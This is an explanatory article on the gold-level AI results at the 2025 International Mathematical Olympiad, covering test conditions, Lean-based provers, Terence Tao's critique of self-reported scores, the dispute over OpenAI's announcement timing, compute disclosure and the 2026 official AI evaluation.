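# The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: When AI Laboratories Announced Gold-Level Results, and Under What Conditions

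## The Olympiad, the AI systems and why test conditions matter

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for students who have not yet started university. It began in 1959, and each country sends a team of up to six. In July 2025, within two weeks of that year's exam on Australia's Sunshine Coast, three companies announced that their AI systems had fully solved five of the six problems, which would have earned a student a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result first, on 19 July, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google DeepMind followed on 21 July and the start-up Harmonic on 28 July. The Chinese company ByteDance reported that its system had solved four problems in time. The AI systems were not contestants and received no medals, so the first three results are more accurately called gold-level scores.

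The four companies' tests differed in how long the systems ran, how much computing power they used, and whether people rewrote the problems beforehand.

### The exam

Contestants sit two sessions on consecutive days, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. According to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, an essay in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, contestants may use only pen and paper and may not communicate with anyone, and graders award each answer between 0 and 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Most of the marks are for the proof. Volunteer mathematicians known as coordinators mark the scripts and agree the scores with the leaders of the national teams.

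Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, the next 17% silver and the next 25% bronze, so the score needed for gold changes from year to year. It was 29 in 2024 and 35, the equivalent of five complete solutions, in 2025. Of the 630 contestants in 2025, 72 won gold. Scientific American reported that 26 of them scored above 35, including five with perfect scores, so the other 46 had the same score as the AI systems.

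So many students scored 35 because the first five problems were much easier than the sixth. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a scale on which 5 is easy and 50 is what he calls brutal. An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Chen's ratings for the 2025 problems as 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15 for the first five and 50 for Problem 6. All three AI systems with a gold-level score solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6.

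### The four systems

OpenAI tested an unreleased "reasoning" model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described it as an experimental research model in the announcement, which the forum post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces. The model read the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without internet access or software tools.

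Google DeepMind also submitted natural-language proofs. Its system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the Gemini model explores many possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) add in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the company trained this version further on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and included general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. The software developer Simon Willison noted that it too ran without tools or internet access.

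The other two systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Harmonic's Aristotle drafts an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas (small intermediate results) and translates those into Lean. A search program then tries to prove each lemma one step at a time, and Aristotle revises the lemmas that fail. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) contrasts this with ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes a whole Lean proof and uses the error messages to try again. For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover also generates thousands of conjectures, tries to prove or disprove each, and keeps the true ones as building blocks. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) states in its summary that the system proved five of the six problems, but the proof of Problem 1 came after the deadline. Both companies used a separate program for the geometry problem.

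### Lean and formalization

A Lean proof is code. Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts the code only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A writer can leave a gap by typing `sorry`, and Lean then treats the proof as unfinished.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, explains the appeal of writing proofs in Lean in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. If a stranger mailed her a handwritten proof, she would need hours to find out whether it was brilliant or nonsense. A computer could check the logic of a Lean proof, so she would only have to understand what the theorem states.

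People still do that last task, which is why it matters to distinguish formalizing a statement, which means writing the question in Lean, from formalizing a proof, which means writing the argument in Lean. Chen and colleagues give a toy example that begins `theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by`. Everything before the `:=` is the statement. The proof comes after it and shows first that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, and combines the two. Lean checks the argument against the question as typed. It has no access to the original English, so if someone mistranslates the question, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

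Mistranslation is a risk. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, tested DeepMind's automatic translator on 50 representative IMO problems shortly before the 2024 contest. Lean experts judged 60% of its translations correct overall, with 81% correct for algebra but only 33% for combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

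Many olympiad problems ask the contestant to find an answer ("determine all functions such that..."), but a Lean theorem has to state the answer it proves. A person or a program must therefore guess the answer before the proving can start. Harmonic and ByteDance both used a language model for this.

Lean catches errors that are easy to miss in prose. One of Aristotle's informal drafts for Problem 4 stated that a certain sequence of positive integers becomes strictly decreasing and eventually constant, which is impossible because a constant sequence is not strictly decreasing. Aristotle fixed the mistake while translating the draft into Lean. If the draft had been the final answer, a human marker would have had to find the mistake.

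### The 2024 result

The questions about test conditions in 2025 began with results from the year before. On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together scored 28 points on that summer's IMO, one short of gold. AlphaProof, which works in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem on the paper, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

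The conditions were very different from those of the exam, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) acknowledged. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others, while students had nine hours for all six.

Hubert and colleagues later explained why AlphaProof took days. For the problems that asked for an answer, a Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. It then worked on the remaining theorem using a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. A language model produced hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general. AlphaProof tried to solve these variants and trained on each success until it could prove the original.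 This process took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved.

No AI system had reached a gold-level score when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* surveyed the field just before the 2025 exam. It was an open question whether one could, and whether it could do so within the students' time limit, working from the problems as the students read them. Luong and Lockhart presented both the score and these conditions as the advance of 2025. They reported that Gemini worked from the official text and finished within four and a half hours.

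### Tao's argument about test conditions

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and himself an IMO gold medallist, posted a warning on the social network Mastodon in July 2025. People tend to think of AI capability as one quantity, he argued, so that a task is either within reach or not. In fact the capability of the same technology can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help that it gets, and with how its makers report the results. He asked his readers to picture the leader of a national team who is free to change the format of the exam:

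- The leader gives the students several days for each question. A wrong approach then costs little, because there is time to start again. Tao added a science-fiction version in which the clock still shows four and a half hours, but the students sit in an expensive machine where months or years pass for them. Running many copies of a model at once is the nearest real equivalent, and a limit on wall-clock time does nothing to prevent it.
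- The leader rewrites the questions in a form that the students find easier. Finding a workable way to set up a problem is part of solving it, and the leader has now done that part. Translation into Lean is a rewriting too, though it does not always help: Chen and colleagues found some contest problems that are fairly simple in prose and very hard for Seed-Prover to prove in Lean.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants such as Lean, textbooks and the internet. These prevent slips, expose a faulty step before anyone marks it, and may turn up a similar problem with its solution.
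- All six students work on the same problem and tell one another about partial results and dead ends, so nobody repeats a failed attempt.
- The leader suggests promising approaches, and steps in when a student spends too long on a hopeless one. Choosing the approach is often the hard part.
- Each student hands in a solution and the leader submits only the best. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of the six succeeds would be 74%. The leader does have to be able to tell which solution is right.
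- If no student finds a satisfactory solution, the leader submits nothing, and nobody ever learns that the team took part. This improves no one's mathematics. It removes the failures from the record, and the published scores look better as a result.

In all these cases the students still produce the answers themselves, but Tao argued that a team that might not always win bronze under normal rules could reliably win gold under some of the altered ones. He concluded that one should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, without a controlled test whose method the competitors had not chosen. He would not comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. He named no company, and later added that he had no single result in mind.

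Some readers took this as a refusal to compare AI with people at all. In the discussion under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter called it a form of denial. Another replied that Tao allows the comparison but wants it done to a research standard, which fits his words better.

DeepMind's own measurements support his point about resources. Hubert and colleagues ran AlphaProof on the same past IMO problems, excluding geometry, with two different amounts of computation. It solved 33% with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips per problem, and 58% with 500 chip-days per problem, including the practice on variants. Riehl objected specifically to selection. She argued that AI models often generate many solutions and submit the one they grade highest, and that students would probably score better too if they could pool their work like that.

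### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted Tao's objections as valid but thought they mattered much less than they seemed to. He argued that almost any high-school student would still nearly always score zero, even if granted every change on Tao's list except proof assistants, internet searches and hints strong enough to earn a point by themselves. He also thought it fair to run many processes in parallel, since AI systems can do that in real use too. In his view, as long as the models had no outside tools and no internet, the remaining differences mattered mainly for ranking models against each other.

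Tao's argument is about students who are already close to a medal, for whom a change of format can decide its colour, while Mowshowitz's is about ordinary students, who could not produce a proof with any amount of extra time. So Mowshowitz is right that five correct proofs show an ability that very few people have, provided that no person or website supplied the ideas. For OpenAI's model, we have only the company's word that none did. Mowshowitz's argument applies less well to Aristotle and Seed-Prover, because it leaves out proof assistants and both systems depend on one. Tao shows that test conditions can change a score substantially, but not that they did so in July 2025.

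By that summer the leading models were closer to Tao's students. Epoch AI points out that Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from the 2025 US olympiad by May. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, gave the IMO paper to the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro and let it choose the best of 32 attempts. When Epoch AI counted the best of four such rounds, the model had solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on two others. For a system that close to the gold threshold of 35 points, selection and extra computation could plausibly account for much of the remaining gap.

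Mowshowitz's distinction is also difficult to use for judging progress, because that requires comparing the models of 2025 with those of 2024. The change in conditions makes DeepMind's rise from 28 points to 35 more impressive, since Gemini had less time and no translator. The change in problems makes it less impressive, since the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 is rated 40 on Chen's scale and none of the five solved in 2025 is rated above 25. Epoch AI concluded that the real gain was in reliability: with a single submission for each problem, the OpenAI and Google models wrote five prose proofs without a logical gap.

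## The request to wait and the dispute over OpenAI's announcement

Some mathematicians were already worried about how AI companies would report their results. In late June 2025, about two weeks before the contest, members of the Lean community's chat forum were guessing at the AI systems' scores in a thread called *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025). They did not know who would take part. One member had heard that DeepMind's AlphaProof team was not interested, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like failure, but he thought this could be a bluff. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, worried that companies would keep quiet about poor results and wrote that he was nervous about chaos in July. Joseph Myers, a coordinator at the 2025 contest, pointed out that a company in a hurry could well publish while many of the people who might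 comment were busy at the IMO or travelling home from Australia.

There was a precedent for waiting. In 2024, Google DeepMind's team promised to share nothing until the competition was over, according to Oliver Nash, who worked on the project and has since left the company. He explained in *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025) that the IMO is an event for kids, who should have time to celebrate before companies advertise themselves. But this was one company's promise, and Nash did not mention a fixed number of days.

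### Invitations and the 16 July meeting

The organisers of the 2025 IMO said in their closing-day statement that, for the first time, they had invited a selection of AI companies to a fringe event, where the companies presented their work to students. The same companies privately tested their models on the new problems. OpenAI ran its test separately, and Axios reported that Google had officially entered but OpenAI had not.

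The IMO and OpenAI disagree about why. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, says that the IMO invited OpenAI and the company did not respond. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an X post that Willison reproduced that the IMO emailed OpenAI in about May about a version of the contest in Lean. He said that OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and that nobody approached it about a natural-language option.

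Both accounts could be true if there was more than one invitation, perhaps one to a Lean contest and another to the fringe event. Otherwise one of the two men is wrong about whether OpenAI replied, and the emails would show which. The plans for Lean seem to have been vague. Buzzard had written to the organisers to suggest an official Lean translation of the problems and got no answer, and Myers knew of no plan to produce one. A natural-language route existed by July, since coordinators marked DeepMind's prose proofs. Myers thought in June that any company wanting this should already have been talking to the organisers.

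The students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July. According to the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin, the companies cooperating with the IMO met its representatives in person on the second day, and they agreed that announcements should wait until at least 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony. Samin did not name his sources, but Harmonic publicly gave the same date a few days later, so the date at least seems reliable.

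On 17 July Dolinar emailed the coordinators, who replied with concerns about attention for the students, payment, and scientific transparency. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* expresses similar doubts about transparency. It says there were no formal agreements or rules on how AI companies took part, and no details of what official IMO certification would involve. Students have less privacy than the companies, because the IMO publishes their scores even when they get zero on a problem.

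"No formal agreements" is hard to reconcile with Samin's report that the companies had agreed on a date. Perhaps the companies had only a spoken understanding with whoever met them on 16 July. If so, many of the people marking the students' scripts may never have seen any terms, and a company that wasn't at the meeting would have had no written terms to read.

### Four announcements in nine days

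Alexander Wei posted OpenAI's result on X on Saturday 19 July. The post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 17:50 in Queensland, or 00:50 in California. DeepMind had announced nothing by then, but about nine hours earlier someone had posted a screenshot of a Chinese-language chat in which one person asked whether DeepMind had gold too and another confirmed it.

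At the closing party that evening, Myers talked to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general. She was happy for him to pass on the general feeling among the coordinators and the Jury, which includes the national team leaders. They thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the IMO, when the attention should be on the students. Myers added that coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. He said that he could not speak for the IMO or its Board, and that he had not had a chance to ask Dolinar.

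On 20 July, Harmonic posted that it would publish its result on 28 July. Justin Asher, a researcher, had started a thread on the Lean forum called *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025). He agreed with another forum member, Jason Rute, that discussion of OpenAI's model should stop until the other companies had announced, out of respect for the students. The pause lasted less than a day. DeepMind published its result on 21 July, and somebody in the thread asked whether the embargo could now be declared over.

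ByteDance followed on 23 July. Harmonic, which waited longest, kept to its date and announced its result in a live broadcast on X on 28 July. It also had a product to promote, and used the accompanying press release, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), to launch a test version of an iPhone app.

### Whether OpenAI knew about 28 July

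According to Brown, OpenAI spoke to a member of the IMO Board before publishing. He said the member, whom he did not name, asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did so. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," he wrote.

Two people appeared to contradict him. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred to the Board's original request to "all AI labs". The day after OpenAI's post, Samin wrote that the organisers had directly asked OpenAI not to publish straight after the contest.

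Neither statement is strong evidence. Hassabis knew what the Board had told DeepMind, but he had no obvious way to know whether the message had reached a competitor. Samin was relying on a friend, and he later quoted someone whose account suggests the opposite. This person, who was involved in the cooperation, expected that OpenAI could have joined the 16 July meeting if it had contacted the IMO in advance. The person supposed that by staying away, OpenAI had in effect chosen not to cooperate, and so not to know what ground rules the others had accepted. If OpenAI did not know the rules, nobody had directly asked it to follow them.

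Dolinar's statement that OpenAI never answered an invitation does not settle the matter either. An invitation to take part is not a request to wait, and if the companies chose 28 July as the date only at the meeting, an earlier invitation could not have included it.

There is no good evidence that anyone asked OpenAI to wait until 28 July, and those who accused it of breaking an embargo went too far. Still, it is odd that a Board member asked so much less of OpenAI than the Board had asked of the other companies. Perhaps the member had not been at the meeting, or thought the date applied only to the companies that had agreed to it. OpenAI could probably have learned the date by asking the member what the other companies were doing. The fairest criticism of OpenAI is that it did not ask, or did not act on the answer.

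### Before or after the ceremony

Samin's friend also told him that OpenAI had published before the closing ceremony, but this is almost certainly wrong. One of the contest's graders, who strongly disapproved of the announcement and had no reason to help OpenAI, wrote in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) that the announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Brown says that OpenAI posted after the ceremony, at about 6 pm local time, which fits the time of Wei's post, 17:50.

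The announcement did come before the closing party, which was the example Myers gave of announcing too early. Samin's friend may have confused the two events.

The difference matters for OpenAI's defence because the company acknowledges agreeing only to wait until the ceremony ended. It met that condition, announcing its result very soon afterwards.

### How DeepMind came to publish a week early

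DeepMind's timing attracted less criticism, although it also published a week before the agreed date. Hassabis said DeepMind had not announced its result on Friday 18 July because "we respected the IMO Board's original request". He said the Board had asked laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved, and that DeepMind had now "been given permission" to publish.

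A rival rumour on X was that DeepMind had its result on Friday and spent the weekend waiting for Google's publicity department to approve a post. Willison mentioned the rumour, then corrected himself after reading Hassabis's statement.

Hassabis was not neutral, since the statement made his company look good at a competitor's expense. But comments from the IMO's president, Dolinar, give it some support. VentureBeat reported them alongside the announcement, and in them he called DeepMind's solutions "astonishing in many respects". Since he provided praise for the announcement, he presumably had not forbidden it.

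It is less clear who gave the permission and why they gave it that day. In Hassabis's account, the request set conditions but no date, so the Board may have decided that DeepMind had met the conditions by Monday. It may also have seen little point in holding DeepMind to 28 July once OpenAI's result had been widely reported. The second explanation seems at least as likely. If it is correct, OpenAI's post ended the waiting period for a company that had agreed to it.

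It is also unclear whether the permission covered everyone. ByteDance published two days after DeepMind, but it is unknown whether ByteDance had its own permission. Harmonic waited the full time, either because the IMO did not release it or because it preferred to keep a date it had already advertised.

### The criticism and the replies

The grader complained mainly that the students deserved the limelight for much longer than an hour, having worked extremely hard without the whole internet or huge amounts of computing power to help them. According to the blog post, staff from another AI company (Google, by later accounts) came to the celebration that evening and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Other companies then rushed to publish, and press coverage of the contest turned to the AI models. The grader thought that coverage would otherwise probably have gone to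 the students.

Myers complained more broadly that the announcement was typical of AI companies that take whatever they can get without regard for anyone else. As an example, he said programs that copy websites for AI training data had apparently overloaded the system in which the contest's coordinators enter scores, so the organisers had to take down the public live scoreboard. Buzzard called OpenAI's haste "distasteful" when everyone else was waiting, and objected that the forum's discussion was only adding to the hype. VentureBeat collected ruder posts by members of the public on X, which accused OpenAI of disrespect and praised DeepMind for its integrity.

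OpenAI's defenders could reply that the company broke no agreement because it had made none. Brown said the company waited until the ceremony ended to avoid taking attention from the students. OpenAI did nothing wrong by the standard Nash described for 2024, when DeepMind promised silence until the competition had finished, though Nash clearly thought the students should get some time to celebrate as well.

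Not all the coordinators were publicly indignant. Evan Chen, who marked Problem 3, published his recollections in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) the day after Harmonic's announcement. He congratulated the researchers on their progress and did not complain about the timing, but he found comparisons between human and computer medals more distracting than helpful.

Dolinar holds that the publicity helped the IMO. He heads an organisation that benefits from being well known, so he has an interest in saying this, but the critics still have to answer his point. Many of the news outlets that covered the AI results would probably not have covered a school mathematics contest otherwise. The grader and Dolinar may both be right, in that more people heard of the IMO than in an ordinary year, but a smaller share of what they heard was about the students.

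Waiting until 28 July would not have prevented this, but it would have given the students a little over a week before the same headlines appeared. That benefit was modest, but OpenAI would have lost little by waiting if all its competitors had waited too. However, a company outside the agreement could announce first without penalty, while the companies inside it watched someone else take the credit. DeepMind's early release suggests that such an agreement does not last long once one company has announced.

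On the evidence, OpenAI was discourteous but did not break its word. The coordinators' objection to its manners is fair, especially since the company had time to consult the IMO and still published within an hour of the medals being awarded. The stronger charge, that it knowingly defied a request to wait a week, rests on conflicting second-hand reports.

### The official AI evaluation in 2026

Like Tao, the grader had wanted the companies tested under rules they did not set themselves. The 2026 contest partly met this wish. The students sat the exam in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). This time companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*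 (2026). Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote, said that the test strictly prohibited human intervention and that the companies sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

This removes some of the confusion of 2025. A company that wanted an official score for prose proofs could get one through the organisers, so it would be harder to complain, as Brown did, that nobody had offered OpenAI this option.

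Companies still announced results within days of the contest's end on Monday 20 July. By Wednesday, Xiaohongshu had announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, described this as the first perfect score by an AI model. The model was still in testing and was the lightest of a family of three. Huawei also announced full marks for its system Celia that Wednesday. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

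If the IMO set a waiting period in 2026, it lasted at most two days. DeepMind had published, with permission, two days after the 2025 closing ceremony, so the organisers may have decided that two days was long enough, though coordinators had wanted a week.

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Asher had predicted that the issue would resolve itself because by the next IMO all the problems would be trivial for AI and nobody would care. He was nearly right about the problems. Outside the official evaluation, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 paper to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. He reported that all four scored 42.

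## Exam time limits and disclosure of compute

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their systems had kept to the students' time limit. ByteDance's system needed days, and Harmonic's technical report contains no running time. These differences matter less than they seem to, because a company can run as many machines at once as it can afford. The amount of computation would be a better measure of effort, but the companies disclosed very little about it.

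### Running times

Wei's announcement for OpenAI described two exam sessions of four and a half hours each, the same as the students had. Luong and Lockhart gave Gemini's limit as four and a half hours, presumably also for each session. Neither announcement gave times for individual problems, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to the limit.

Both companies were reporting on themselves. The IMO certified DeepMind's proofs, but according to a note at the end of Luong and Lockhart's announcement, it confirmed only that the answers were complete and correct. Its review did not cover the system or process that produced them, so it did not verify the timing.

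ByteDance's run was much slower, but the company described it in much more detail. ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that Seed-Prover worked for three days and earned 30 points, an IMO-certified score that would have won a student a silver medal. The IMO's deadline was 18 July, two days after the second exam, according to *Seed-Prover*. ByteDance's proof of Problem 1 took another four days and missed the deadline. Later in the year, the company ran a newer system on the same problems and published the times in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025).

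| Problem | Certified points | Search setting in July | Time in July | Time for the newer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Heavy | Four more days after the deadline | 16.5 hours |
| 2 | 7 | Separate geometry program | 2 seconds | 0.01 hours |
| 3 | 7 | Heavy | Three days | 5 hours |
| 4 | 7 | Heavy | Three days | 8 hours |
| 5 | 7 | Medium | Less than a day | 1 hour |
| 6 | 0 | None listed | Unsolved | Unsolved |

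The two points for Problem 1 were presumably for a correct construction (an example showing that the claimed answer is possible), which Seed-Prover found in time. The "three days" must be a rounded figure, because students first saw Problem 4 on 16 July, and a system that started then had between two and three days before the deadline. ByteDance listed Lean searches only for Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, so it is unclear how long Seed-Prover worked on Problem 6, if at all.

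Even the newer system would have had difficulty meeting the students' time limit. It solved only Problems 2 and 5 in under four and a half hours, and its developers had made it faster partly by running more of the search in parallel.

*Aristotle*, Harmonic's technical report, describes the IMO test in some detail but gives no running time in the main text or the appendices. On 31 July 2025, in the thread *Harmonic* on the Lean community's forum (Meiburg, 2025), Riehl asked how long the whole process had taken, first for the program that proposed the answers and then for Aristotle to prove them. A copy of the thread archived in December contains no reply to her question, although two people from Harmonic posted after it. Alex Meiburg, who had started the thread, gave statistics about a disputed Lean command in the proofs, and Tudor Achim, the chief executive, told someone else that the company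 was working on taking Aristotle out of its test phase.

Students saw the first paper on 15 July and Harmonic published its proofs on 28 July, so Aristotle took at most about 13 days. It probably took less, since Harmonic was already promising on 20 July to publish its result.

### Why a time limit does not limit effort

To put numbers on Tao's image of a time-acceleration machine, suppose a company runs 100 attempts at an exam paper in parallel, each on its own machine, for the full four and a half hours. Together the machines do 100 × 4.5 = 450 machine-hours of work, which would take a single machine almost 19 days. The company has kept to the time limit, and would still have done so with 10,000 machines.

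Running machines in parallel is not quite as good as having more time, because one idea often depends on an earlier one. A hundred people who work separately for an afternoon can't do everything that one person can do in 19 days. The claim by OpenAI and DeepMind to have met the time limit is therefore somewhat informative, because it means that the longest sequence of steps that had to happen in order took no more than four and a half hours. The year before, AlphaProof had spent days practising on variants of each problem. But working in parallel is less of a disadvantage when the attempts can share what they find, and Deep Think combines its lines of reasoning before it answers.

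ByteDance described its search settings in enough detail to estimate how much parallel work a real run involved. The "light" setting starts 8 to 16 separate attempts at a proof and revises each one 8 to 16 times. This is equivalent to writing 64 to 256 whole proofs and takes one or two hours. The "medium" setting adds a light search for each difficult lemma that the main attempt leaves unproved. The "heavy" setting generates conjectures, 5,000 by default, and runs a light search on each. It then ranks the facts it has proved and uses the best few hundred in a medium search on the original problem.

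Those 5,000 light searches would take from seven months to more than a year if run one after another. Seed-Prover solved Problems 3 and 4 with the heavy setting in about three days. To get through the first batch of conjectures in that time, it would have had to run roughly 70 to 140 searches at once for each problem. This estimate is rough, since easy conjectures finish early and ByteDance may not have used the default number, but it illustrates how much computation a reported time of three days can involve.

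A single system can also take longer on one problem than on another while using fewer tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The start-up Axiom Math published times and token counts for its results on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Its prover used 2.9 million tokens in 43 minutes on one problem, but only 249,000 tokens in 112 minutes on another.

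### What the companies disclosed about compute

None of the four companies gave total machine-hours, tokens or cost in its main account of the July 2025 runs, although ByteDance later published a partial figure.

OpenAI's researchers said the model thinks for hours, and they partly credited scaled-up test-time compute, which means letting a model do more computation while it answers a question rather than during training. Luong and Lockhart credited "parallel thinking" but did not mention how many lines of reasoning Gemini followed at once. These descriptions are too vague to distinguish ten parallel attempts from ten thousand.

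Harmonic was more specific about the kinds of effort involved. It wrote that getting the best performance out of Aristotle required scaling it up in three ways:

- The search for proofs used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- Many copies of the part that drafts proofs and lemmas ran in parallel, so as to sample a wide range of approaches.
- Individual copies went through several rounds of revising their lemmas.

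Harmonic also retrained Aristotle during the test. Aristotle tried the main problem and all the lemmas from the various drafts, and if the problem remained unsolved, Harmonic trained the model on records of those attempts before the next round. What the model learned from one draft could then help with the lemmas of another, and the company observed that this sped up progress during the IMO run. The programs that checked Lean steps ran on many ordinary processors in Google's cloud, and Harmonic could add or remove machines as demand changed. This description suggests a large operation, but it gives the number of parallel copies only as "many," so readers cannot calculate machine-hours from it.

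In December, ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* gave a partial figure for the older system's compute. Its medium setting used 18 H20-days per problem, equivalent to running one H20, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, for 18 days. The paper gives no figure for the heavy setting. Of the four problems that Seed-Prover eventually proved in Lean, only Problem 5 used the medium setting. The heavy setting must use more compute, and probably far more, because it runs thousands of light searches and then a medium one.

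The newer system solved the same five problems with a budget of about 20 chip-days (480 chip-hours) per problem. If Problem 1 used its whole budget in 16.5 hours, about 29 chips were working on it at once, which is a modest number for a large technology company. We can infer little about the July run from this, though, because the newer system used different methods and had several more months of training.

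A press estimate that the 2025 effort cost more than $1 million has no stated source. It may be correct, but it shouldn't count as evidence because no one can calculate it from what the companies published.

Several people on the Lean forum thought the companies should disclose more. David Michael Roberts argued that they are selling a product, sometimes charging by usage, and that customers would like to know whether a success took 100 attempts and a vast number of tokens. Myers made a scientific argument in a discussion of what a company should reveal if its AI solves an unsolved problem. He wanted the company to list its failures too, and wrote that whether to use a lot of compute on a few problems or a little on many is a basic part of the experiment's design, so it should be public.

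Andy Jiang, another member, found the demand to report failures strange. He compared it to asking a mathematician, after a talk, about all the questions they had failed to solve. But he accepted that success rates matter for a company whose stated goal is mathematical superintelligence. Achim told forum members that the best test was to sign up for Aristotle and try it on a problem of their choice.

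Myers's argument is more convincing. Trying the product shows a customer what it can do today with the resources Harmonic allots to one user, but not what the IMO run required. Jiang's comparison doesn't apply to compute, because people know roughly what a mathematician's working day involves but have no similar sense of what an AI system uses, which might be ten machines or ten thousand.

### A published method using public models

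In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a procedure that has a model check its own work, and ran it with three publicly available models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. With each model, the procedure solved five of the six problems. Huang and Yang published the code and the instructions, so anyone can inspect the method.

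The procedure addresses a specific limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on thinking before it answers, and Huang and Yang found that this is not enough for a typical IMO problem. The first draft almost always used up the whole allowance and was usually poor. They therefore split the work into separate queries, each with a new allowance:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of finding the answer.
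2. It reviews and improves its draft.
3. The same model, now instructed to act as a strict grader, lists the critical errors and the gaps in the justification.
4. Optionally, it reviews that list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to step 3.

The procedure accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps failing. Repeating the check helps because the grader sometimes misses an error, but seldom misses the same serious one several times. Even a draft that needed no corrections would take seven queries, or up to about 229,000 thinking tokens, and most drafts need corrections. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, so counting only the tokens from one successful run would understate the total.

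Without the procedure, the same models earned only 21% to 38% of the available points in MathArena's best-of-32 test, or roughly 9 to 16 out of 42. Repeated attempts alone were therefore probably not enough. The gain came from spending the extra computation on finding and repairing errors.

Huang and Yang's results call for some caution because they ran their tests after the contest, when solutions were already public. They turned off web search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the exam, so their training data could not have included the problems. GPT-5 came out afterwards, and its training data might have included them. MathArena ran a better test, using the procedure with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which was held after the code was public. The procedure scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants,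 while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

So a gold-level score in 2025 did not require a secret model, though that doesn't tell us what OpenAI or DeepMind actually spent.

### Published prices in 2026

By the 2026 contest, outsiders were publishing costs along with scores. In Das's test, Claude Fable 5 reportedly got its perfect score in 2.5 hours for $51. Das has an interest in the outcome because his firm has invested in Anthropic, which makes Claude.

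Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, ran eight models on the same problems and got different results. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 41 points for $17.20, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 42 for $3.23. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had a perfect score in Das's test, got only 35, for $5.13. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above that year's cutoff for gold, for 12 cents.

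The 12-cent price covers only the single best run, but Cline ran each model several times and took its best score on each problem. Anyone repeating the procedure would have to pay for all the runs. Tao warned about this kind of selection, although Cline disclosed it.

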